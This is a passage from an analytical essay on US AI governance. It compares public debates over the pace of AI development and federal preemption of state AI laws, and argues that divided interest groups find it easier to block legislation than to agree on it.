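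The debate about pace meets the four conditions less well than the one about preemption. Newspapers and newsletters published sharp criticism of the companies, but the companies supplied most of the facts, including the incident reports and the measurements of how fast AI was improving research. Some critics may also have stayed quiet for fear of losing money. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that several safety groups privately agreed with a statement attacking Anthropic but were afraid of losing funding or relationships if they signed. He signed it and has advised Musk's xAI, so his account needs support from someone without a stake.

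Company leaders, their employees and well-known critics exchanged most of the feedback. People who might lose their jobs to faster AI development took almost no part in deciding its pace, which is a serious failure of inclusion. Amodei answered his critics in public, as the fourth condition requires. Trump dismissed the case for guardrails without addressing it, and no written statement includes the military promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

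### Whether separate publics can only block

The preemption dispute suggests that groups with little in common can stop a measure more easily than they can agree on one. Each group had only to conclude that the moratorium was worse than existing law to oppose it, but writing a federal law together would require them to settle which models it covers, who audits them, who pays the auditor, who may stop a release, who is liable for damage and what the states may still do. Even with only two possible answers to each question, there would be 64 possible bills, and a group that preferred one of them might find another worse than no law.

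The statement that Hendrycks signed shows the same pattern. According to Hashim and colleagues, its signatories include Nate Soares, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone; Émile Torres, who considers such predictions a harmful ideology; and "Beff Jezos", the online name of a leading accelerationist. All three could condemn Anthropic for seeking power in the name of safety, but it is hard to imagine them all supporting the same law on the pace of AI.

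But the American system makes it easier for everyone to block legislation, whether or not they belong to separate publics. A bill normally has to pass both houses, win 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto. The supporters of preemption are wealthy, well organised and largely agreed on what they want, yet they have not passed a law either after more than a year of trying. Utah's HB 286 combined the concerns of parents and AI safety advocates, and it failed after the White House opposed it, not because those groups disagreed.

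State legislatures also passed 131 AI laws in 2025, by CCIA's count. Many of these laws probably responded to a single group's demands, so separate publics did not have to agree on much. Blocking the moratorium left states free to keep passing such laws. If the ten-year clause had become law, California could not now be considering a cap on recursive self-improvement, because it could not have enforced one until 2035.

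Congress can pass a law about AI when the groups involved want different but compatible things. On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a bill that speeds up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects and requires new data centres to pay for their extra electricity demand or build their own power supply. Both parties supported it (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Builders got faster permits and households got some protection from higher bills, and nobody had to agree about AI itself. The law also limits who can challenge a project on environmental grounds and gives them less time to do it. The woman beside the planned data centre may therefore pay less for electricity than she had feared, but find it harder to sue over her water.
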